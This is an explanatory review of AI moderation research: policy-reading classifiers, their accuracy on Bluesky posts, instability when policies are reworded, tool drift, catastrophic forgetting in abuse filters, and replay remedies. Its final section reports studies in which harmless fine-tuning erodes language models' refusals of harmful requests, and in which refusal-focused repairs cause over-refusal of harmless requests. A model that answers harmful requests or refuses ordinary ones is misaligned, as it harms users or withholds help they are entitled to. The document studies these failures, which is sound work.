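OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, works this way. It comes in two sizes, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and anyone can download it. It takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons about them in writing, and gives a decision. OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. To teach that model to apply policies in general, OpenAI rewarded it for matching human experts' judgments of how a policy applied. If the gardening forum decides to allow teasing about technique, its moderators can edit one sentence of the policy, and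 the classifier will judge the next post under the new text.

Other developers have built smaller versions. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model that accepts a custom policy and has two modes, a fast one for screening live traffic and a slower one that outputs its reasoning for audits. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a 3-billion-parameter model that turns every policy into a yes-or-no question about the content.

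The policy has to name every harm that the operator wants to catch. *SingGuard* (2026) defines the policy as a list of rules, P = {r₁, …, rₙ}, and requires the classifier to answer with one of those rules or with "safe". A risk outside the list may therefore count as safe. If the forum's policy omits fraud, the seller of the fake rose cure gets through, even if the underlying model could recognise a scam.

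Operators can also show the model examples, a technique called few-shot prompting. The prompt contains an instruction, a handful of labelled posts and the new post, and the model infers the new post's label without any change to its weights. Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, used this to let individual users block or unblock toxic posts, spam and negative remarks, and found that a single example or definition could be enough. Their results were weaker on real posts from the social network Mastodon, where the F1 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, was 0.795, compared with 0.887 on standard benchmarks. Most of that loss was recovered, with F1 rising to 0.875, when they replaced the examples with Mastodon posts and added a reason for each label.

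In *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms*, Bonagiri, Li and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach on YouTube videos with six kinds of harm, from hate to clickbait. Language models given as few as eight examples beat both Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service. But the comparison favours the language models because neither service was built to find clickbait.

### Accuracy and cost on a real platform's policy

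The most useful test so far uses the policy of Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts by hand under that policy. They then gave several models either the written policy, at about 3,000 words, or ten past decisions for each type of harm, plus ten safe posts. These are some of the results on 1,000 randomly chosen posts:

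| System | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Written policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Past decisions | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Written policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 | Written policy | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Written policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own list of harms | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Shieldstral | Written policy | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
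| Bluesky's own system | – | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

General models did better than Bluesky's own system, mostly because that system missed nearly everything. Still, almost half of the posts Gemini flagged were harmless. Only 2.7% of the random posts were harmful, so each harmful post changes recall by about four points, and small differences in the table mean little. The labels also depend on the researchers' reading of the policy. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' detailed rules, so Majumdar and colleagues used those of Hive, a company that automates some of Bluesky's labels.

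A definition of harm can be hard to change once a model has been trained on it. Meta trained its guardrail, Llama Guard 4, on one list of harms. Supplying Bluesky's policy instead raised its F1 from 0.14 to 0.24, but Llama 4, the general model it derives from, scored 0.44 with the same policy. Training on Meta's list seems to have made Llama Guard 4 worse at following a different definition.

Shieldstral's developers trained it to follow different policies and report an F1 of 91.3% on a test with fine-grained categories of harm. On random Bluesky posts, it caught nearly everything harmful but flagged 34% of all posts. The two results differ partly because harmful posts are rare on a real site, but the classifier also wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless posts. An operator would therefore need to test such a classifier on ordinary traffic before relying on it.

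OpenAI's own tests are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes tests that gave gpt-oss-safeguard several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger version scored 46.3%, against 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 32.5% for the model from which OpenAI developed gpt-oss-safeguard. Because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong, accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. With ten policies and independent errors, for example, 46.3% would correspond to about 93% accuracy on each. The policies were OpenAI's own, so the result doesn't show how well the model handles a policy of a kind it has never seen.

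The same model had an F1 of 82.9% on a public set of examples that OpenAI had labelled in 2022. That set no longer quite matched OpenAI's rules, so OpenAI had to adapt one of its current policies to account for changes since then.

A written policy is also expensive to apply to every post. Majumdar and colleagues paid $26 to $49 to label their 4,000 posts with Gemini, and longer policies cost more. At the higher price, labeling the 1.14 billion Bluesky posts they collected from March to December 2025 would have cost about $14 million. Supplying past decisions instead of the policy made Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower and did not improve F1.

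OpenAI reduces the computing power needed by running small, fast classifiers first and sending only the relevant content to Safety Reasoner. Even so, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labeled examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Changing one sentence of the policy

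High accuracy under one policy doesn't show that a model will respond correctly when the policy changes. Majumdar and colleagues leave that question open, but an experiment in *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) comes close to answering it. The experiment used 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted communities have reclaimed, meaning they use the words about themselves with pride or affection. Community members had labelled each use as reclaimed or derogatory.

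Chance and Chang first gave these posts to ShieldGemma, a Google guardrail that takes a written policy, with its standard hate speech policy. They then added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. F1 for identifying reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labeling every post "reclaimed" would have given an F1 of 0.74. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two uses apart. The larger fall for reclaimed posts suggests that the statement had some of its intended effect, but not much.

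Among general models, adding definitions to the prompt moved GPT-4o and Gemma 2 closer to the community's labels but moved Llama 3 and another open model, WildChat, further away. Chance and Chang also compared the models' explanations before and after adding the definitions. Models given the definitions repeated vocabulary from them whichever label they chose, so an explanation that cites the new rule is weak evidence that the model has applied it.

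Rewording a policy can also change decisions that nobody meant to change. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested this by paraphrasing the instructions to four small models. On one benchmark, OLMo-2-7B's false positive rate rose from 5% to 17% and its false negative rate fell from 33% to 24%. Just swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" raised its false positive rate to 31%. The paraphrase barely affected Qwen2.5-7B on the same benchmark. These models date from 2024, and larger ones may be steadier.

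This kind of error rate matters because a rule revision usually affects few posts. In the archive example, 9,700 of the 10,000 labels should stay the same. If the new wording accidentally flips 3% of those, that makes 291 unintended changes, almost as many as the 300 intended ones. An operator can check for this by running the old and new texts on posts the revision should not affect. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that prompts containing a moderation policy are too unstable to use without such evaluations. *Case as Judge* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing each post with stored cases, whose labels an operator can change directly.

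### What still needs training

Once someone has decided what the rule should be, a policy-reading classifier can take on a new exception or type of harm without training, provided that the text describes it in terms the model already understands. More detail usually helps. In Majumdar and colleagues' test, adding Bluesky's enforcement details to short definitions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an AI system researched and drafted full policies from a short description of each harm. Classifiers using these drafts did better than classifiers with only a definition or some examples, and in several areas they came close to those using expert-written policies.

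New slang is a similar case. A moderator can add "turnip" to the policy with an explanation, but only after noticing that members have started using it as an insult.

However the rule is worded, the classifier needs the relevant context in its input along with the post. Whether a slur is reclaimed often depends on who wrote it, and whether a reply is a threat may depend on the previous ten messages.

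Editing the policy also leaves the rest of the system unchanged. Suppose the forum uses a small trained filter to choose which posts the policy-reading classifier sees, as OpenAI does in some areas. If the forum bans something new and the filter doesn't recognise it, the classifier never sees those posts, even though it has the updated policy. A chatbot's refusals can also lag behind. OpenAI trains its main reasoning models on its safety policies, so the guardrail can apply a revised policy at once while the model keeps following the old one until it is retrained.

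### When the scoring tool changes

Researchers also use classifiers to measure how harmful other systems are, so a change in the classifier can look like a change in those systems. The best-documented case is Perspective API, a toxicity classifier that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw retrained from time to time, often without announcing it.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old text. The text came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether a language model continues them with toxic text. When the set was published in 2020, Perspective rated 21,744 of the openings as toxic. In February 2023 it rated only 11,676 of the same openings as toxic, a fall of 46% (the paper gives 49%) that came entirely from changes in the tool.

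The change also altered published comparisons between models. HELM, a benchmark run by Stanford researchers, had ranked 37 language models by how often they produced toxic text. It added models over time and kept each model's original score. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The toxicity scores of 13 models changed, which moved 24 models in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place.

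Research on reducing toxicity has the same problem. One method, UDDIA, had a published toxicity score of 33.2%, but the same outputs scored 23.6% on a newer version of Perspective a few months later. If another team had tested a new method on the newer version and scored 28%, it would have looked about five points better than UDDIA's published score, even though it was more than four points worse than UDDIA on the same version.

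A toxicity classifier that never changes falls behind new slurs and coded language, so keeping the tool fixed would not have solved everything. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that providers number their versions and announce updates, and that researchers publish their models' outputs so others can rescore them. They also suggest that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, the older results need rescoring too. OpenAI took a similar precaution when it ran its new mental health tests on both versions of GPT-5, and it warned that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

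Rescoring text with Perspective will soon be impossible. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a replacement with Perspective on the same text, but they won't be able to get a Perspective score for anything a new model writes.

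## Why does a filter trained on new abuse forget the old?

Some systems that use a policy-reading classifier still screen content first with small trained filters, which need retraining as abuse changes. Sequential fine-tuning can teach the gardening forum's filter to catch fraud but make it much worse at catching insults, even if none of the new examples suggests that insults are allowed.

### One set of weights and one loss

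A neural network uses the same weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, for every post. Training moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how far the model's outputs are from the correct labels. In sequential fine-tuning, the loss covers only the new examples. If those examples are all about fraud, training will make a change that slightly improves fraud detection even if it ruins insult detection. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes this as the cause of catastrophic forgetting.

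Suppose the forum's filter has only two weights and already detects insults. It will also detect fraud once the changes in the two weights add up to 2. Plain training moves both equally, by 1 each. But insult detection depends heavily on the first weight and hardly at all on the second, so moving the first by 1 makes the filter much worse at catching insults. Moving only the second weight, by 2, would have worked just as well for fraud.

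Real networks have millions of weights, and usually many settings of those weights perform equally well. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that a good setting for the new task is therefore probably close to the old one, but nothing in the new loss steers training towards it.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) groups the remedies into three families: replaying old examples, penalising changes to important weights, and giving each new task some capacity of its own. An extreme version of the third leaves the old detector unchanged. In *Traceback Translators Against Forgetting in Continual Fake Speech Detection*, Gottardis, Tamiazzo and Milani (2026) froze a fake-speech detector and trained a separate network to translate the features of new recordings into the kind the detector already handled.

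### Replaying old posts

Replay puts the old task back into the loss. In each new round, the model trains on

loss on new examples + λ × loss on saved examples,

where λ sets how much the old examples count. A weight change that ruins insult detection now raises the second term.

The saved set, or buffer, usually has a fixed size. A buffer of 500 posts has room for 100 per task after five tasks, but only 10 per task after fifty. With so few examples, a model can memorise them without learning to recognise similar posts.

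Operators can also save the old model's outputs and train the new model to reproduce them. Von Oswald, Henning and colleagues (2019), in *Continual learning with hypernetworks*, point out that doing this for every old example would in principle be as powerful as joint training, but would require storing all the examples.

### Protecting the important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, needs no old examples once training on a task has finished. It adds a penalty for moving weights that the old task relied on:

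total loss = loss on new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value at the end of the old task, and Fᵢ is its importance to that task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that hold the weights in place, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

Fᵢ measures how sensitive the model's predictions on the old task are to weight i. To estimate it, the developer runs old examples through the trained model, calculates how fast the log-probability of the output changes as the weight changes, squares that rate and averages over the examples. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 examples were enough for a standard set of small images.

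In the two-weight filter, let F be 19 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Moving both by 1 makes the sum in the penalty 19 × 1² + 1 × 1² = 20. Moving the first by 0.1 and the second by 1.9 detects fraud equally well and brings the sum down to 19 × 0.1² + 1 × 1.9² = 3.8. (In practice the penalty also competes with the new loss, so the filter may learn fraud slightly less well.)

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Given the old data, some weight settings are more probable than others, and those probabilities can serve as the starting point for the new task. The exact probabilities are too hard to calculate, so the method approximates them with a bell curve that is centred on the old weights and has a width for each weight that depends on Fᵢ. This approximation treats the weights as independent and is most accurate near the old weights.

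Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels in a different fixed way. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalising changes to every weight equally preserved much more of the first task, but the network then failed to learn the second properly. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned new tasks while retaining the old ones. Over much longer sequences, however, the method can make a network too rigid. When von Oswald and colleagues used it on 100 such tasks, the network kept its old skills but never reached high accuracy, a failure that Chaudhry and colleagues call intransigence.

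### Generating weights for each task

A third remedy gives each task its own weights without storing them all. It inserts adapters, which are small blocks of trainable layers, between the layers of a frozen language model. A second network, called a hypernetwork, generates the adapter weights for each task from a short numerical description of the task. The forum would have one description for insults and another for fraud.

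The hypernetwork can forget too, because all tasks share it. von Oswald and colleagues therefore added a penalty, which *Learn Continually, Generalize Rapidly* (2021) adapted to language models:

1. Convert each training example for a task into a list of numbers, average the lists, and store the average as the task's description.
2. Before training on a new task, feed the hypernetwork all the stored descriptions and record the adapter weights it generates.
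3. While training on the new task, penalise the squared difference between those recorded weights and the ones the hypernetwork now generates for the old tasks.

The hypernetwork's own weights can change freely as long as it still produces the same adapters for the old tasks. This is a looser restriction than elastic weight consolidation, which holds individual weights in place. Von Oswald and colleagues found almost no forgetting on the 100 digit tasks.

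Results on language tasks are less consistent. On one sequence of tasks in *Learn Continually, Generalize Rapidly*, the regularised generator ended with an average accuracy of 77%, compared with 53% without protection, 56% with weight consolidation and 78% with joint training. On a longer sequence with only 90 examples per class, the generator reached 56% and the unprotected version 44%, but weight consolidation fell to 7%. Answers had to match the correct text exactly, so a model could score far below random guessing.

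The generator also needs the right task description as input. A moderation system can handle this by checking for each kind of abuse separately, but each check needs different adapters and so a separate pass through the language model, which means 26 passes per post for 26 kinds of abuse. Von Oswald and colleagues also tried choosing the task description that gave the most confident answer, which works only if the model's confidence is reliable.

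### Twenty-six kinds of abuse in sequence

Omrani and colleagues tested weight consolidation and the regularised generator on real abuse data. Their benchmark has 84 tasks in English from eight sources: Twitter, Reddit, Wikipedia, the social network Gab, the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the Civil Comments news platform, chat dialogues and synthetic text. The datasets follow 15 labelling schemes. Each task is a yes-or-no question about one label, such as whether a comment is a threat. They use 26 tasks, presented in sequence, to measure forgetting, and the other 58 to measure how well a model learns from a few examples.

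The datasets come in order of publication, with the labels inside each one in random order. The stream begins with personal attacks on Wikipedia and ends with hateful tweets from 2020 and 2021. All the models build on BART-base, a small pretrained language model. One design trains ordinary adapters and the other generates them. These are the average AUC scores over the 26 tasks:

| Training | Design | Just after learning | At the end |
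|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | Adapters | 0.882 | 0.518 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | Generator | 0.878 | 0.617 |
| Weight consolidation | Generator | 0.881 | 0.676 |
| Regularised generator | Generator | 0.882 | 0.792 |
| Joint training | Adapters | – | 0.873 |
| Joint training | Generator | – | 0.834 |

Every sequential method learned new tasks about as well as models trained on one task each (0.879 for adapters and 0.870 for the generator), so protecting the old tasks did not noticeably hold back learning of the new ones. For the generator design, joint training ended 0.217 above sequential fine-tuning. Weight consolidation closed about a quarter of that gap. The regularised generator closed about four-fifths of it, but still ended 0.081 below jointly trained adapters.

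Omrani and colleagues did not test replay, so their results don't show whether replaying a few stored posts would have worked better. Reordering the tasks changed the average scores a lot when there was no protection against forgetting, but barely changed them for the regularised generator.

### What the averages hide

The results for single tasks vary far more than the averages suggest. Each cell below gives the AUC just after learning the task and at the end, except for joint training, which has only one score.

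| Task and place in the stream | Sequential adapters | Weight consolidation | Regularised generator | Joint adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks, 1st | 0.963 → 0.541 | 0.955 → 0.897 | 0.960 → 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Threats, 4th | 0.987 → 0.864 | 0.986 → 0.741 | 0.983 → 0.747 | 0.981 |
| Abusive tweets, 9th | 0.977 → 0.165 | 0.975 → 0.686 | 0.974 → 0.912 | 0.973 |
| Abuse of a person, 22nd | 0.868 → 0.482 | 0.883 → 0.660 | 0.881 → 0.613 | 0.893 |
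| Hateful tweets, 26th | 0.927 → 0.771 | 0.938 → 0.916 | 0.947 → 0.945 | 0.945 |

The regularised generator kept nearly all of its ability to detect personal attacks through 25 further tasks, but its score on abuse of a person fell by 0.268 after only four more tasks. An operator therefore can't assume that the oldest skills are the ones at risk. The generator's score on threats fell from 0.983 to 0.747, and this was the only one of the 26 tasks on which the unprotected adapters ended with a higher score.

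The unprotected adapters scored 0.165 on abusive tweets, meaning the filter usually ranked those tweets below harmless ones. This is far worse than guessing, and forgetting alone would not produce it. The last task may be the cause, because the adapter model seems to have used one output for every task, so after the final round that output measured hatefulness. The final dataset labels "offensive" tweets separately from "hateful" ones, so tweets that were merely offensive probably counted as negative examples, and training lowered their scores. But the dataset's definition of hate includes threats against people because of an identifying trait, which could explain why threat detection held up.

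Some of the measured loss must have a cause other than forgetting. The unprotected adapters scored 0.927 on the 26th task just after learning it and 0.771 at the end, although no training took place in between. The two tests must have differed in some other way, perhaps by using different saved copies of the model. The 0.518 average may therefore overstate how much the unprotected adapters forgot. The regularised generator's two scores on the 26th task differ by less than 0.002.

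Only about one test comment in 440 was a threat. Despite its high AUC, the regularised generator had an F1 on threats of just 0.13 immediately after learning them, and 0.01 by the end.

### Fifteen hate ideologies

*Lifelong Learning of Hate Speech Classification on Social Media* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2021) was the first study of continual learning on hate speech. It used tweets from 42 hate groups, which the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American organisation that monitors extremism, sorts into 15 ideologies. The model had to identify the group behind each tweet, so the study measures forgetting on a different problem from ordinary moderation. Each ideology was one task with 5,000 training tweets, and the replay methods below could keep 1,000 tweets in total.

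The table gives the average micro-F1, which counts every tweet equally, over the tasks the model had met so far:

| Method | After 5 tasks | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.062 |
| Weight consolidation | 0.204 | 0.068 | 0.073 |
| Replay of random tweets | 0.444 | 0.158 | 0.152 |
| Qian and colleagues' method | 0.498 | 0.473 | 0.446 |
| Joint training | 0.671 | 0.372 | 0.386 |

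A small network fine-tuned on five tasks in sequence scored zero on the first four. Replacing it with BERT gave the same average score, so a lack of capacity was not the problem.

Weight consolidation barely helped. Qian and colleagues argue that it suits similar tasks, whereas these ideologies differ sharply in vocabulary and topic. Replay did better at first, but each ideology's share of the memory shrank from 200 tweets after five tasks to about 67 after fifteen, and its score dropped by two-thirds.

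Their own method uses the same memory but fills it with representative tweets, each stored with the model's internal representation of it at the time. Later training penalizes changes to those representations. Picking the tweets at random instead lowered the final score from 0.446 to 0.309, and removing the component that learns the representations lowered it to 0.113.

The method's final average score was higher than joint training's, but the method still forgot. Its score on whichever ideology came first fell almost to zero. Qian and colleagues explain that a sequentially trained model scores high on its latest task, which raises its average, while a jointly trained model has to learn a harder mixture all at once. Joint training is therefore not a true upper limit here. When every group counts equally, regardless of how many tweets it posted, the method's F1 is only 0.051, so it rarely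 identified the smaller groups.

### Making 500 posts go further

One way to compensate for a small replay buffer is to create variations of the posts in it. Senarath and Purohit (2025), in *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems*, did this with Wiktionary, a volunteer-edited dictionary that covers more slang than most. Before each training round, their system replaced some words in the stored posts with synonyms or more specific terms. It also reworded new posts before choosing which to store.

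They trained BERT on three datasets, each divided into five tasks by the target of the abuse, such as religion or gender, with a buffer of 500 posts. The final accuracy over all five tasks was:

| Dataset | Sequential fine-tuning | Replay of random posts | Replay with reworded posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 12.9% | 64.2% | 76.2% |
| HateXplain (Twitter and Gab) | 6.7% | 15.5% | 46.7% |
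| YouTube, Twitter and Reddit comments | 11.8% | 25.7% | 43.4% |

Some of this improvement comes from how the test worked. The model had to choose among the labels of all five tasks without knowing which task a post belonged to. "Hateful" was a different label for religion than for gender, so a filter that recognised a post as hateful but picked the wrong target got no credit. The benefit is smaller when measured by AUC, which is calculated label by label. On Civil Comments, AUC was 61.0% for sequential fine-tuning, 83.7% for random replay and 85.8% with rewording, so most of the gain there came from replaying posts rather than rewording them.

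Choosing synonyms by meaning also helped little. The full system tried to match the sense of a word to the post's label, so that "dingbat" in a hateful post would get a synonym for the insult and not for the printer's ornament. Picking related words at random did almost as well, with accuracies of 75.9%, 46.2% and 43.3%. Without any rewording at the replay stage, accuracy returned to roughly the level of ordinary replay. So the variety or number of replayed posts probably made the difference. Senarath and Purohit did not compare their system with one that repeated the stored posts more often, which would have helped show whether variety or number mattered.

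### Nine kinds of disguise

Forgetting is milder when only the form of the abuse changes. In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) disguised comments from a standard toxicity dataset in nine ways, including altered spellings and distracting text around the comment. A filter based on BERT learned one disguise at a time, with 2,584 training comments for each. After the ninth, its accuracy, averaged over four orderings of the disguises, was 78.3% with sequential fine-tuning and 85.9% with joint training. The filter judged whether comments were toxic in every round, so later training was less likely to reverse earlier decisions than in the stream of 26 tasks.

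Standard remedies added little. Weight consolidation reached 79.3%, and several other continual learning methods did worse than no protection, the lowest at 63.0%. Kang and colleagues' system, ContiGuard, reached 86.5%. It uses a large language model to infer what a disguised comment probably means and which parts seem toxic, and combines this with the comment. It also trains the filter to rely on features that separate toxic from harmless comments, and replays a few stored samples while keeping their internal representations stable.

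The language model's suggestions mattered more than the stored samples: final accuracy was 82.0% without the suggestions and 84.7% without the samples. Kang and colleagues argue that the suggestions link different disguises, because two altered spellings of one insult lead to the same explanation. If so, the new round conflicts less with the old ones to begin with.

But the suggestions also make detection easier in general. After the first disguise, when there was nothing yet to forget, ContiGuard already scored 87.2% and the jointly trained filter 84.1%. The joint filter apparently had no access to the suggestions, so ContiGuard's small lead at the end doesn't show that it forgot nothing. Calling a large language model for every comment is also slow. Kang and colleagues tested a version that uses the model only in training, which handled about 220 comments a second and still did well on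 a separate set of comments that people had disguised.

### Can an operator keep the old posts?

Joint training and replay both require old abusive posts. Storage, one reason researchers give for not keeping them, is a weak objection for short text and a more serious one for video. Kirkpatrick and colleagues object that the memory for replay grows with the number of tasks, and Qian and colleagues call unlimited memory unrealistic. But elastic weight consolidation, the method Kirkpatrick and colleagues propose, also has to store one importance value per weight, as *Continual Learning* (2020), a thesis on replay, notes. For BERT, which has about 110 million weights, those values take as much space as roughly 1.5 million full-length tweets.

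The compute needed for retraining is a better argument, since Omrani and colleagues point out that joint training takes more of it with every added task. But one of their runs through all 26 tasks took only about 12 hours, so an operator with a filter of that size who still has all the data can probably retrain on everything.

Privacy is a harder problem to solve. Abusive posts often contain personal information about the people they target. To replay examples of members posting each other's home addresses, the forum has to keep some of the posts that contain them. Omrani and colleagues acknowledge that some of their datasets may identify individuals, and they suggest scanning them with a Google tool that finds sensitive data. The forum could also replace real addresses with invented ones, and the filter would probably still learn to detect this kind of post.

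When a member deletes a post or closes an account, the forum may also have to remove its stored copy, which leaves fewer examples for replay. Removing the copy doesn't undo the post's effect on the filter's weights.

*Learn Continually, Generalize Rapidly* presents the regularised generator as an answer to the privacy problem, because it stores one averaged description per task and no real examples. Omrani and colleagues' results suggest that this can preserve most of a filter's performance, with occasional large losses like the one on threats. A model could also generate artificial old posts for replay, but von Oswald and colleagues warn that errors in such data tend to build up over time. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* treats this decay, which comes from training models on generated data, as separate from forgetting, so an operator could introduce it while reducing forgetting.

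Throwing the posts away also makes it harder to update the filter when the rule changes. If the forum decides to allow teasing, its moderators can relabel the stored clown posts and replay them with the new labels. If the forum kept only importance values or averaged descriptions, it would have no posts to relabel. Both penalties would keep pulling the filter towards the old rule, so the forum would have to switch off the protection for insults and collect new examples.

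## How do language models lose safety training when they are updated?

Developers update language models for many reasons unrelated to harm, such as teaching them to program. A refusal is only one kind of text a model can write, and these updates can change the same weights that make it refuse harmful requests. A filter, by contrast, only decides whether to flag a post, and its operator usually retrains it because abuse has changed.

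Suppose the gardening forum adds a chatbot and fine-tunes it on 5,000 questions about pruning. The original model would have refused to explain how to poison a neighbour's dog. The fine-tuned chatbot may explain it, even though nothing in the pruning questions suggests that such requests are now acceptable. This failure raises the attack success rate. If the forum repairs it by training the chatbot on refusals, the chatbot may start refusing to explain how to get rid of slugs, which is over-refusal.

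A language model also has options between answering and refusing. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training based on whether the model's output is safe, so the model can withhold the dangerous part of an answer and still offer something useful. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than the earlier o3 model.

### Why refusals are easy to overwrite

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations for why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of a reply, or only a small share of the weights, so a small change can undo it. Models may also drift back towards what they learned in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, because pretraining used far more data than safety training. Other explanations concern the fine-tuning examples, some of which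 seem to do more damage than others. These explanations could all be partly right.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, attribute the loss of safety training to the wording of refusals. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to 1,000 harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for harmless prompts appeared in only about 1% of replies. A model they trained to give one fixed refusal learned it within about 100 training steps, as quickly as it learned an unrelated sentence. A model can learn a stock refusal without learning much about why each request is harmful, which may make the refusal easy to lose.

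They then trained three pretrained models on 9,000 harmless prompts and 1,000 harmful ones. The harmful prompts came either with stock refusals or with replies that explained what was wrong with that particular request. Next, they fine-tuned the models on 10,000 harmless instructions. The table gives the share of harmful test prompts that drew a harmful reply before and after this second round:

| Model | Trained on stock refusals | Trained on explanations |
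|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

The models trained on explanations ended up safer, partly because they were safer to begin with. The increase in harmful replies was clearly smaller with explanations only for Llama (26 points, against 38 with stock refusals). For Qwen it was slightly larger (30 points, against 26). In a test on Llama, over-refusal was similar with both kinds of reply. Explanations therefore help, but after one round of training on harmless data, these models still gave harmful replies to most harmful prompts.

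### Three tasks and 500 stored prompts

A common fix is replay, which here means mixing stored safety examples into each update. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) compares two ways of training on the same stored examples. One trains the model on supplied answers, and the other trains it to copy the pre-update model's outputs.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used two released chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They trained each model on three tasks in turn (writing Python code, summarising German text and answering science questions), with 5,000 examples per task. They used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones, and merged the added weights into the model after each task.

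Without replay, safety got worse in all six possible orders of the tasks. The average attack success rate on 240 harmful requests rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama, though the size of the rise depended on the order. Three rounds of training on code alone also raised the rate, by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama, so safety can get worse even without a mixture of tasks.

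The buffer held 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts with helpful answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept only prompts that the original model had already handled correctly. The same 500 examples joined the 5,000 new ones in every round, making up about 9% of the training data. The model was trained to minimise

loss = task error + β × error on supplied answers + α × distance from the original model's outputs.

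- **Task error** measures how improbable the model finds the correct answers to the new task. It is low when the model gives a high probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word). This term contains nothing about safety.
- **Error on supplied answers** is the same calculation for the stored prompts. It pushes the model towards the stored refusals for harmful prompts and the stored helpful answers for harmless ones.
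- **Distance from the original model's outputs** also uses the stored prompts. Before choosing a token, a language model calculates a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. This term is the average squared difference between the updated model's scores and the original model's.

Setting α and β to 0 or 1 gives four versions: no replay, supplied answers only, copying only, and both. Researchers call the copying-only version dark experience replay.

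A hypothetical example shows how the two replay terms differ. Suppose the original chatbot, asked how to poison a dog, starts a refusal with probability 0.6 and an answer with probability 0.4. Training on pruning questions lowers the probability of a refusal to 0.3, so the error on the supplied refusal is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. That error falls to 0.51 when the probability returns to 0.6, and reaches zero only when the chatbot always refuses. The copying error reaches zero when the chatbot matches the original scores, which restores the original 40% chance of a harmful answer. It rises again if the chatbot becomes more likely to refuse than the original.

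Copying the original model's behavior preserves its faults as well as its refusals. This makes sense if the original behaved well, but it can't correct a model that was already too permissive or too cautious.

### Fewer harmful answers, more needless refusals

The original Mistral was too permissive and the original Llama was too cautious, at least on difficult requests. The table shows results after all three tasks, averaged over three of the six orders. XSTest and the hard section of OR-Bench both test for over-refusal. XSTest has 250 harmless requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado drew 500 from the OR-Bench section, which is more difficult.

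| Model and training | Attack success rate | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral**, original | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Supplied answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Copying | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
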